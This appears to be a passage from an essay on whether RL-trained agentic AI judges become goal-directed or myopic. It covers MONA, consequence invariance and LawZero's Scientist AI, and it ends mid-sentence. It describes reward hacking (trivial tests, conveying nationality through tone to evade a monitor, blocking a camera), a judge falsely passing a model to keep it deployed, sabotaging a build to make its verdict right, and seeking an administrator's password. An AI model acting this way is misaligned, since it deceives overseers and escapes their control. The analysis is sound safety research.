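### How a tool call comes to be reinforced

A little algebra shows where the instrumental behaviour enters. Suppose that, at some point in a case, the judge runs code with probability $p$. It reaches the right verdict with probability $q_1$ if it runs the code and $q_0$ if it doesn't. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is $pq_1 + (1-p)q_0$. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, traces that include the call have an average advantage of

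$$q_1 - \big[pq_1 + (1-p)q_0\big] = (1-p)(q_1 - q_0)$$

Training makes the call more likely only if $q_1$ is larger than $q_0$. A script that counts letters easily meets this condition, but one that measures the length of two condolence messages probably doesn't. The only reward is for the final verdict, which may come many steps after the call.

The same holds for opening a file, making a plan or repairing a broken test. Training credits all these actions with the reward for the verdict, so it is not myopic at the level of single actions. A developer who wanted that kind of myopia would need another objective, such as an overseer's approval of each action.

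Reinforcement learning can also train a judge to use tools less. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge called Arbiter to decide whether programs written for coding competitions are correct. In a diagnostic run, they based the reward only on the verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were wrong, Arbiter could be right 85% of the time by rejecting everything, and testing programs would increase its reward only if it led to correct verdicts more often than that. Arbiter's average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to below one. Its reward kept rising, while its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

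### Judges with longer episodes

Deng and colleagues responded by rewarding evidence. When a program is wrong, the judge now receives a reward of only 0.05 for the correct verdict alone. It gets another 0.05 for a working input generator, 0.10 for a legal input, 0.75 for an input that makes the program fail, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. When a program is correct, the judge receives the full reward of 1 for accepting it. The training system checks the counterexample privately, after the judge has finished.

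With this reward, Arbiter's accuracy rose from 71% to 87% on a benchmark in which a third of the programs are correct. Arbiter can make up to 30 tool calls and averages 14 to 19 turns, depending on the benchmark. The same model already averaged 12 to 17 turns before training, so most of the improvement came from using turns better rather than taking more of them.

In one of its traces, Arbiter pursued one subsidiary aim to serve another. It compared a program with a slow but simple solution on 100,000 random inputs and found no difference. It then built a large input to test the program's speed, corrected that input because it broke the problem's rules, measured the running time, and accepted the program. Correcting the input earned no reward of its own and helped only because the timing test would have been useless without it.

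*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simpler reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its judge checks maths solutions in two roles. In one, it follows the argument from the premises to the answer, and in the other, it works back from the answer to check whether it meets the problem's conditions. In each role, the judge makes a plan, works through it with Python available, and gives a verdict. Together the two roles average 11.3 rounds but only 1.6 tool calls, so most of the episode is reasoning in text.

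When choosing among 128 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a standard set of maths problems, the trained 4B judge picked a correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an untrained model of the same family and size. But the researchers prescribed the sequence of plan, check and verdict and had the judge imitate 15,000 examples before reinforcement learning began, so one can't attribute all of the judge's planning to the reward.

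*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge of computer tasks to decide what to check and when to stop. A second model, left untrained, carries out the checks on the live machine. The judge can order at most two rounds of checks. Ordering none increases both the reward for a right verdict and the penalty for a wrong one, and failing to reach a verdict gets the lowest reward. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. An untrained judge using GPT-5.4 asked for a slide-by-slide comparison and never reached a verdict. The trained judge looked for a single slide without notes and stopped after finding one.

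Training raised the 4B judge's agreement with the true outcomes from 69.6% to 74.1%, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks. GPT-5.4 with worked examples in its prompt reached 68.7%. Training used only desktop tasks, where agreement rose 8.3 points, compared with 4.0 on mobile and 1.3 on the web. A 1B judge gained far more, including 21.8 points on the web, but its agreement there started at only 40.5%. Much of its gain may have come from learning to return usable verdicts at all.

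A judge can also learn to search without any reward for its own verdicts. In *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one role is to read a text summary of a computer task, choose a screenshot and ask a question about it, for up to eight rounds. The researchers trained a 9B model to imitate larger models doing this. Its F1 score on their benchmark was 74.2, close to the 74.9 of much larger models in the same framework. The models it imitated may themselves have learned to search through rewards.

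### Nothing after the verdict earns a reward

In all six reinforcement-learning recipes, the reward depends on what the judge wrote and on a label or a check of its evidence. It does not depend on whether anyone later deploys, retrains or discards the graded model. A judge would lose reward if it failed a good submission so that the model would be retrained. But passing the submission so that the model would be deployed would earn the same reward as passing it because the work was good.

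Developers can also shape a judge by choosing which saved version to keep. Whitehouse and colleagues and Xu, Chen and colleagues chose by accuracy on held-out judging tasks, so this selection also considered only whether the judge's verdicts were correct, not their later effects. Wang and colleagues froze their judge before using it to train a computer-use agent, so the resulting 3.2-point rise in the agent's success rate did not feed back into the judge.

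Some rewards depend on more than one grading episode. In one version of J1, the judge earns the reward only if it picks the better answer whichever order the two answers appear in. When a judge scores one answer at a time, J1 and TIR-Judge reward it for giving the better answer the higher score, so the reward for each score depends on the other. But the linked episodes concern the same pair of answers, and the verdict in one does not affect what the judge sees in the other. Continuing to train a judge on how well the models it graded turned out would be a much larger change, because the reward would depend on the consequences of its verdicts.

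Training that does not reward a preference won't necessarily remove it. If a model already prefers that certain other models be deployed, judge training penalises this only when it leads to a wrong verdict on a labelled case. Most of these cases are maths problems, chats, programs and routine computer tasks, where such a preference would rarely affect the verdict.

### Trained judges and prompted agents

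Many agentic judges have had no such training. *WeaveBench* (2026) grades long computer tasks with GPT-5.5 running inside OpenClaw, a general agent framework. The agent can open the files it is grading, view images one at a time and read the record of the work. Each case starts in a new process with no history from earlier cases. The judges in *AgentHorizon* were also general models with prompts and tools.

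We can infer little about what such an agent is pursuing from the rewards described above. Its developers may have trained it to repair programs, win games or please users, and success in those tasks often requires changing something in the world. Starting a new process clears the agent's memory of other cases but does not change its weights, so any goals it learned from that training remain when it is asked to grade.

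Specially trained judges have part of the same problem, since they also start as general models. J1 started from Llama and used only 22,000 pairs for its judge training, while TIR-Judge started from Qwen3 and used only 26,000. If the training recipe penalises drift from the starting model, the penalty helps preserve what the model had already learned. Still, the developer of a specialised judge knows what the last stage of training rewarded, and can choose a starting model with a simpler training history.

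### How much of premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is right that rewarding verdicts can produce instrumental behaviour. TIR-Judge-Zero learned when to run code without a teacher, and *VeriCUA*'s judge learned which checks were worth requesting. After training, both use their resources more effectively to reach a particular result, which fits a broad definition of goal-directedness.

It's less clear that the judges pursue the right verdict as a goal. A large set of habits, such as "count with a script" or "look for one counterexample", would produce much of the same behaviour. AgentV-RL's maths judge also did well on programming and on questions that require combining several facts, which suggests it learned something more general than a list of tricks, but general habits of careful checking would transfer too. A judge that found another way to reach the right verdict when its usual method was blocked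 would be stronger evidence of a goal, but this was not tested in these papers.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach judges to search. Arbiter stopped searching when guessing got more reward, and SeekJudge learned to search by imitation. Training for correct verdicts probably makes many agentic judges more goal-directed within a grading episode. But the reward doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, so any concern for later consequences would more likely come from the underlying general model.

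## Short-sightedness at each step, over one verdict and across many verdicts

The recipes in the previous section give a judge good reason to look ahead within a grading episode, but not beyond the verdict. Whether to call such a judge myopic depends on which of three horizons is meant: the next action, the current verdict, or everything after the verdict, including later gradings and whatever people do with the result.

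### One decision at three horizons

Suppose a judge is grading a replication and can take at most one step before answering. A right verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one earns nothing. If the judge answers at once, it is right 60% of the time and averages 6 points. If it first runs a slow test, it loses 1 point but raises its accuracy to 90%. It can instead write a note about how this kind of code tends to fail, also losing 1 point. The note doesn't help with the present case, but it raises the judge's accuracy from 60% to 65% in each of the next 20 gradings, which is worth 20 × 0.05 × 10 = 10 points.

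The table gives the average points at each horizon, with the best choice in bold. The last column adds only the change that the action causes in later points.

| First action | Next action only | Current verdict | Current verdict and next 20 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | **6** | 6 | 6 |
| Run the slow test, then answer | −1 | −1 + 9 = **8** | 8 |
| Write the note, then answer | −1 | −1 + 6 = 5 | 5 + 10 = **15** |

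A judge with step-level myopia picks each action for that action's immediate reward, so it answers at once. A judge with verdict-level myopia chooses what is best for the current verdict alone, so it runs the test. A judge that also considers later gradings writes the note.

The note is harmless, but the same long horizon can favour a false verdict. Suppose the judge has run the test and knows that the submission fails. On this verdict alone, failing it earns 10 points and passing it earns none. But a pass would keep the submitting model in use, and this judge finds that model's work easy to grade. Its accuracy over the next 20 gradings would rise from 60% to 70%, which means two more correct verdicts on average, worth 20 points. When those gradings are counted, the false verdict earns 20 points, compared with 10 for the honest one.

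Premise 4 is about this last kind of case. Step-level myopia would prevent both the false pass and the slow test, and a judge that never runs slow tests is not much use for open-ended work. Verdict-level myopia prevents the false pass but still allows the test.

### Letting an overseer look ahead

Training can be myopic at every step and still produce a judge that runs the slow test, as long as an overseer looks ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a method of this kind at Google DeepMind called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval).

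They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. They focused on hacks that need at least two steps. People find these hard to spot, partly because an early step can undermine the checks on a later one.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state $s_i$ learns to choose the action

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \Big)$$

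Here $r$ is the reward for one step, $T$ is the last step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what might happen. The sum gives an early action credit for the rewards it makes possible later. Purely myopic training drops the sum:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \; r(s_i,a)$$

MONA drops the sum as well, but adds a second kind of immediate reward:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \big)$$

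The first term, $r^I$, is the ordinary reward for the step. The second, $r^A$, is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

In the example, an overseer who expects the slow test to raise accuracy to 90% gives it 9 points of approval. The test now scores −1 + 9 = 8 immediately, compared with 6 for answering, so a judge with step-level myopia runs it. An overseer who also cared about the next 20 gradings would give the note 16 points of approval, for a total of 15, and the judge would write the note instead. Under MONA, the overseer therefore sets the judge's effective horizon by deciding what to approve of, and that horizon can extend beyond one verdict.

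The overseer has to base approval on how good the action looks, not on what happened after the agent took it. The overseer can be a person, another model or a team that spends weeks researching the likely effects.

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit as a theorem about a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward in its objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects each later state in turn. The objective includes the reward at every step, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. Under MONA, the action still affects later states, but the objective includes only $r^I$ and $r^A$ for the current step, and later states don't affect those rewards.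 The agent therefore has an incentive to control only the current state and its two rewards.

The agent still has an incentive to control approval, so it can gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem covers only the incentives that the objective creates, and a trained model can have other motives.

### What MONA did in three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. The methods differed only in whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

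In the setting closest to grading, a model writes the tests for its own work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, then wrote a program and earned reward for each test the program passed. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Over ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained this way had a higher measured reward than the MONA model, but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model also tried easy tests during training, but didn't settle on them because it earned no reward for making the next step easier.

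In the loan experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raising doubts about identical finances when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, and the same change did not affect its score.

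The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each move costs 0.01. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera's view can score twice. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and finished. The team also trained neural networks on this task and released the data. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from that data that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time.

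MONA's advantage disappeared when approval was based on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of a model make the decision for each rewrite and used the reward it earned as the approval. The model in training learned to steer the frozen one through the tone of its rewrites, and nationality affected decisions again. A developer would make the same mistake by running the rest of the grading after a judge's tool call and scoring the call by whether the verdict was right.

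The results also depend on having a good overseer. The grid experiments took approval from a known good policy, sometimes with random noise added. Heath replaced this with simple classifiers trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly did one run per setting. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat.

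The experiments with language models had only two steps, far fewer than Arbiter takes to judge a program. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post about the paper, that longer trajectories made it too hard to design environments where reward hacking was easy to see. So it is unclear how well MONA would work on an episode as long as a real grading.

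### Approving a judge's tool calls one at a time

A developer training a judge with MONA would have an overseer rate each tool call before anyone knows what it returns. In the replication case, the overseer would rate the judge's proposal to open the plotting script and, separately, any later proposal to search for the code behind a saved file. The judge would get no extra reward if the search revealed a fabricated result.

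In the comments under the post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, suggests relaxing this slightly for agents that use computers. Shah would let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, which seems safe and should prevent silly errors such as approving a click on the wrong link. Shah also suggests treating perhaps a hundred small actions as one step. For a judge, one step might then be a complete check, such as rerunning an experiment and comparing the output with a table. Larger steps reduce the overseer's work, but MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. In the test-writing experiment, for example, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

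This protection would matter most when nobody knows the right verdict. Suppose people reward a judge according to how convincing they find its final report on a research project. Ordinary reinforcement learning could teach the judge to choose tests that give tidy results, since those make the report more convincing. Under MONA, the judge would be rewarded for choosing a test only through the approval that choice received at the time, and an overseer could mark down a suspiciously easy test without guessing what the judge would later do with it.

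MONA would add less to the recipes described earlier, which rely on cases with known answers. A judge that writes easy tests for those cases will pass bad work and lose reward, so the final reward already discourages easy tests if the labels are reliable. Farquhar and colleagues also do not recommend MONA for current systems, since developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking in other ways.

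But a judge trained with MONA cannot learn a search strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. Suppose that files' modification times turn out to be a good sign of copied results. A judge rewarded for correct verdicts could start checking them by chance and keep doing so, but a judge trained with MONA would keep checking them only if the overseer saw why it helped. The judge could explain its reasons first, but that would give it an incentive to write persuasive explanations. Farquhar and colleagues compare this limitation to a famous move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which experts would not have approved in advance because they took it for a blunder.

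How much a judge loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the true long-run value of each action under the best policy, MONA also finds a best policy. If approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from that point on, the agent does at least as well as the expert. A developer can also compromise by letting credit flow back over a few steps. In the grid, this helped when approval was noisy, but longer horizons eventually brought the cheating back. The recipes in the previous section use the longest horizon, with credit flowing back through the whole episode.

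### Does myopic training give myopic decisions?

MONA changes what training rewards, but a model may still make decisions in ways that training did not reward. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that a MONA agent might think about its goals and pick one action that commits all its later steps to them. Training gives it no incentive to do this, but a model that does well in training for other reasons might be inclined to do it anyway. They trace the concern largely to discussions such as Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training*.

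Ngo starts from the equivalence described earlier, that the same far-sighted behaviour can be best under either kind of training. Ngo also thinks overseers will find it very hard to score single actions. They have to foresee how each action will turn out, rather than just recognise a good final result, and may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent.

Ngo also doesn't accept that myopic training protects the overseer from manipulation. A model might write a novel one paragraph at a time while planning a bestseller that is also propaganda for AI. To rate the opening paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may sway the rating. An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail is safe from its influence, but probably can't tell whether the opening leads to a bestseller.

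Shah agreed that myopic training is unlikely to produce myopic thinking, but defended the training because small errors in a reward can make disastrous behaviour worthwhile, while small errors in approval usually can't. For example, one agent learned to drive a racing boat in circles to collect points, which a person judging each action would not have approved. Ngo answered that an overseer who notices bad behaviour can penalise it under either scheme. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether people can base approval of an action on anything other than its estimated consequences. Shah thought they could, at least if the overseer was more capable than the agent.

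I find Shah's side stronger for judges, because errors in rating single steps stay small. An overseer who overrates test suites will get a judge that runs too many of them. If the error is in the final reward, for example because labellers tend to pass any project with a detailed log, a judge might learn to arrange its whole investigation around producing or praising logs. An overseer can also usually see why a judge should open a results file without imagining the rest of the investigation, so Ngo's point about prediction applies less to grading than to novel-writing.

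Hubinger also claims that a system can reason about the long term without having long-term goals, if it has goals only for its own output. For instance, a judge's goal might be to return the verdict that five careful experts would reach after a month with the files. To grade a research proposal, it might have to predict how the experiment would go over the next two years. But it would have no reason to make the experiment succeed or fail, because that would not bring its verdict any closer to the experts'.

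Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the far-sightedness lies in the work itself. His example was a design for tiny machines that have to act together over hours and days. Something has to choose those effects and find a way to bring them about, and calling the designer myopic doesn't change that. Another participant, on Yudkowsky's side, argued that a system that faithfully imitates a far-sighted process will also copy any tendency that process has to deceive, while an unfaithful imitation will lose the abilities that made the process worth copying.

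Hubinger's answer was to imitate only processes that would not deceive anyone. Yudkowsky replied that real imitations are imperfect, and that the imperfections become dangerous when people use the imitations for enormous amounts of work. Hubinger also conceded that simply training a model to imitate such a process would probably not produce the kind of system described. He claimed that such systems can exist and are simple enough for developers to aim at.

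Yudkowsky's objection is weaker for judging than for design. A machine's designer has to choose its effects, but a judge deciding whether a script produced a certain number only has to find out what happened. Even a judge making a forecast about a research proposal doesn't have to make anything happen. The objection is somewhat stronger when the judge writes detailed advice on fixing the work, because that advice is a plan for someone else to carry out.

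### What connects one verdict to the next

A judge can affect later gradings only if something carries the effect forward. Memory is the most direct route. You et al. describe judges that keep lists of past failures, categories of cases and templates for criticism, and use them in later cases. The note in the worked example is a memory of this kind. The January version of their survey also covers judges that store a user's preferences and past feedback, so the user's reaction to one verdict can influence the next. Other kinds of memory only carry evidence between steps of a single grading and need not outlast the verdict. Wiping all other memory between cases would close this route, but the judge would lose what it had learned.

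Verdicts can also change the work a judge sees later. If a developer uses verdicts to train the submitting model, a lenient judge will tend to produce a model adapted to leniency, and the same judge may then evaluate that model's next submissions.

A frozen judge, like the one Wang and colleagues built, can't learn from these changes. If developers keep updating the judge, the source of the labels matters. TIR-Judge-Zero retrained on its own successful traces, but outside labels determined which traces were successful. If a judge's own earlier verdicts served as the labels, any leniency in them would become its new standard. The judge could drift a long way like this even if it gave no weight to later verdicts.

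Through such a connection, a verdict may affect the next submission and therefore the next reward. The judge has an incentive to exploit this only if training gives the earlier verdict credit for the later reward. The same distinction between influence and incentive appears in MONA's theorem for individual steps, and the reasoning carries over if each "step" is a whole grading.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead training pushes a model to care about results. In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Carlsmith distinguishes the stretch of activity that developers call an episode from the stretch over which training pushes a model to care about results. His test case is an agent that can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training is myopic about days, the agent should take the point. Carlsmith reports that in 2020 experiments of this kind by Krueger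 and colleagues, simple policy-gradient agents did take it. But some agents trained with another algorithm, Q-learning, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later days.

The reason seems to be that Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. An agent that gives points away tends to start the day with a gift from the day before, which adds to that day's total and makes giving look better than it is. A judge could likewise overrate lenient verdicts if those verdicts tended to bring it easier cases.

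GRPO, the policy-gradient algorithm used to train many of the judges described earlier, gives some extra protection against a judge learning to bring about easy cases. It scores each attempt against other attempts at the same case, so the judge gets no credit for the case being easy. A developer would lose this protection by training on a series of gradings as a single episode, which would be a natural way to teach a judge to write useful notes. With MONA, the developer could instead have an overseer approve each note based on how useful it looks.

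Choosing between trained models can favour longer-term planning even when the training algorithm doesn't. Carlsmith imagines training 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeping the one that does best in the last game, which favours agents that sacrifice early games to prepare for it. Similarly, a developer who tried several judges and kept the one whose verdicts led to the best models would be selecting judges for the consequences of their verdicts. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection pressure to be much weaker than direct training in many cases.

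### How a judge could come to care about what follows

Premise 4 does not follow from the other three, because a judge can look ahead to its verdict without valuing anything beyond it. If its training gives no feedback from the real-world effects of its verdicts, a property known as consequence invariance, the judge also has no incentive to start valuing those effects.

It could come to care anyway, because different goals can earn the same reward. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that learns to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. "Get as many coins as possible in ten minutes" and "get as many coins as possible, ever" may do equally well, and training might produce the second because it is easier to learn. Similarly, when every training case stands alone, a judge would act the same way whether its goal was "get this verdict right" or "get as many verdicts right as possible".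 Only the second goal gives it a reason to keep an easily graded model in use, as in the false pass above.

This seems to me the most plausible way for agentic training in particular to make premise 4 true. It depends on a fairly strong version of premise 3. The judge has to pursue accuracy as a goal, because a judge that has learned only a set of checking habits has no goal that could turn out broader than its developers intended. Developers can't tell from the reward alone how broad the goal is, so they would have to test, for example, whether the judge's verdicts change when only the stated consequences of those verdicts do.

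Keeping training cases separate doesn't rule out the broader goal, because it removes both the incentive to pursue that goal and the penalty for doing so. A developer could include some linked cases in which a wrong verdict now makes later ones easier, and reward the judge only for the current verdict. A judge that gave a wrong verdict to make later ones easier would then lose reward. That should push it towards the narrower goal, although a judge that understood the purpose of these cases might learn to behave well only on them.

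## Whether a judge that only seeks the truth is safer than one with goals about the world

A judge that has come to pursue right verdicts has an epistemic goal, which means it aims to have accurate beliefs or give accurate answers. A judge that wants the submitting model to stay in use has a world-directed goal, which is a goal about how things turn out. A judge with a world-directed goal has a reason to misreport whenever the truth would lead to an outcome it doesn't want. A judge with an epistemic goal seems to have no such reason, as long as honest investigation is the best way to be right. That may not hold if the judge can run code, because it can then change the work it is grading to fit its verdict.

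One response is to build a judge with no goals, not even epistemic ones. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a detailed proposal of this kind, called the Scientist AI.

### Intelligence without goals

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence is the ability to learn, remember and reason. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal. LawZero wants to pursue intelligence while limiting affordances and goal-directedness. A judge of research projects needs intelligence and many affordances, so most of its safety has to come from limiting its goal-directedness.

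Fornasiere and colleagues set a strict standard for having no goals. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities meets it, but one trained with double weight on one class does not. By this standard, a judge whose training penalises wrongly passing work twice as heavily as wrongly failing it has a slight preference, though only about its own verdicts.

The core of the Scientist AI is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with a returned probability of 0.05. The training data separate established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from things somebody said. In the replication case, the Predictor would learn that the submitting model wrote "the main results hold up", and would treat whether they do as a separate unknown. Likewise, a line in the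 repository telling the judge to pass the work would only be evidence that someone had written that line.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The training must also have the consequence invariance described earlier, so that the effects of an answer never feed back into the Predictor. LawZero explains why with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the result of Brazil's game. The player can be right by predicting a loss and then deliberately playing badly. A training process that waited for the result and rewarded correct forecasts would encourage this, but one that used only data collected before the forecast would not.

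In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues apply the rule to the training objective, each update and the choice of which saved version to keep. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks, but the rule forbids selecting a Predictor because its answers had, or would have, good effects.

They also give the rule a mathematical form. Let $Q$ be the Predictor, $J$ its training objective and $\sigma$ any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. The objective must satisfy

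$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

An objective that favoured Predictors whose answers led to more heads would change under the swap, so it would break the rule.

In their example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing a forecast of "up" makes an upward move more likely. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number to +10, because any push it gives at +3 must be matched by an opposite push at −3. It could still hold the number near zero by pushing down when the number is positive and up when it is negative. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. Passing and failing a model have such different effects that few relabellings would swap them cleanly, so a developer of judges would mostly be relying on the informal rule.

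### Why deception should be rare and costly

Even without such feedback, training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues imagine ordinary code around the Predictor that withholds any answer the Predictor itself rates as too likely to cause a specified harm. A Predictor is dangerous if its released answers still raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit. They group possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures their distance from the ideal answers, and prove that at every point in training

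$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any one group before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one in a billion Predictors is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million.

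The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. Suppose the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot, and the harm requires it to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only if they happened to share some feature that training rewards for other reasons.

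Deception also makes the Predictor less accurate. Training has to include questions about safety, so false answers to them increase the loss. When the Predictor reasons at length, it uses plain-language statements and has to give each one a probability. A false conclusion must be consistent with these statements, with paraphrases of the question and with related facts. One lie therefore tends to require others, and each of them increases the loss further.

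This reasoning is much weaker for a judge whose single verdict matters a great deal. Wrongly passing a harmful model once might be enough to get it deployed, and with the same 1% figure, the chance of that error is 1%. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones.

They also assume that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result, that the ideal answers would be safe enough to release, and that the Predictor starts from random weights. The judges described in earlier sections all started as general language models, so none meets the last condition. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model with their method to see whether it becomes safer. They also propose training many Predictors from different random starts and searching those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$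 is small, but the search could not prove that claim.

LawZero's announcement described the paper as a case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers only the Predictor, which a developer could still put inside an agentic system with goals. Bengio told Rob Wiblin in an April 2026 interview that the same Predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees (Wiblin, 2026), but the published theorem does not cover such agents. An agentic judge built on the Predictor would need something else to decide which tools to use.

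### Choosing checks with a fixed rule

The Scientist AI has no drive to find things out. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages across them and does not look for an experiment to distinguish them. As a judge, it might report a 60% chance that a piece of code is correct without investigating further. A few lines of ordinary code could then determine whether to run a test.

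Suppose the code is correct with probability 0.6, and a test passes with probability 0.95 if the code is correct and 0.3 if it is not. Without the test, the best verdict is "correct", which is wrong with probability 0.4. With the test, the judge calls the code correct only if the test passes. The judge is then wrong if incorrect code passes, which has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, or if correct code fails, which has probability 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The test lowers the chance of a wrong verdict from 0.40 to 0.15, so its value is 0.25.

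A rule can compare checks by dividing this gain by their cost. The table adds two other checks with invented figures:

| Check | Looks fine if code is correct | Looks fine if code is wrong | Chance of wrong verdict afterwards | Gain | Minutes | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skim the log | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.020 |
| Run one test | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.025 |
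| Rerun the experiment | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.032 | 0.368 | 60 | 0.006 |

The rule runs the test first. If the test passes, the probability that the code is correct rises to 0.83, and the rule recalculates the gain from a full rerun. Assuming the checks' errors are independent, a rerun would now reduce the chance of a wrong verdict from 0.17 to 0.03, or by about 0.0025 per minute. If the developer has set a minimum of 0.005 per minute, the rule ends the checking and the judge passes the code.

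The code chose using probabilities from the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues allow tool use on similar terms. A tool call must reduce error on the current question, its result may be used only as evidence, and the calls must not train the Predictor to steer the world. If a developer trains a component to choose tools, that component should be judged by whether it improves predictions.

A rule that looks only one check ahead will miss some useful searches. After the test passes, skimming the log has zero gain, because a suspicious log would lower the probability that the code is correct only to 0.61, and the verdict would still be a pass. Two independent checks of the same quality could together lower it to 0.35 and reverse the verdict, but the rule skips both. The rule also fails when pieces of evidence are useful only together. To find out whether a submission copied a figure from the paper,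 the judge has to open both image files, and it learns nothing from opening only one.

A developer can fix some of these cases by listing the two files as a single check, or by having the code consider several steps at once. Considering several steps quickly takes a lot of computation, since 20 checks can make 6,840 sequences of three. Like the fixed scripts described earlier, the rule can't choose a check that nobody has listed.

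In LawZero's design, a separate generator suggests new hypotheses for the Predictor to assess. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral, because the system acts on its suggestions only with the Predictor's approval. But if a developer rewards the generator for suggesting checks that lead to correct verdicts, it may learn to pursue those verdicts as a goal. A fixed rule therefore removes the need for a learned goal in routine grading, but only partly for unfamiliar work.

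### When sabotage is more accurate than investigation

A judge that does have an epistemic goal may seek more resources and access than its developer intended. Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that a lasting goal of accurate prediction could lead to self-preservation and resource acquisition, as other goals can. If checks carry no penalty, the judge has reason to run any check that might change its verdict, and also to get a larger computing budget or an administrator's password. The fixed rule can't request the password unless someone has put that on its list, but a learned policy might discover that having it helps.

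The judge could also change the facts to make the answer easier to get right. Suppose it can edit the build, the process that turns the source code into a working program. If it investigates honestly with the single test above, it is right 85% of the time. It could instead break the build and answer "fails". If the training system then determines the correct answer by trying to run the program in the same workspace, the judge is right 99% of the time. It is wrong only when the system restores a clean copy.

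The result changes if the training system fixes the label before the judge starts:

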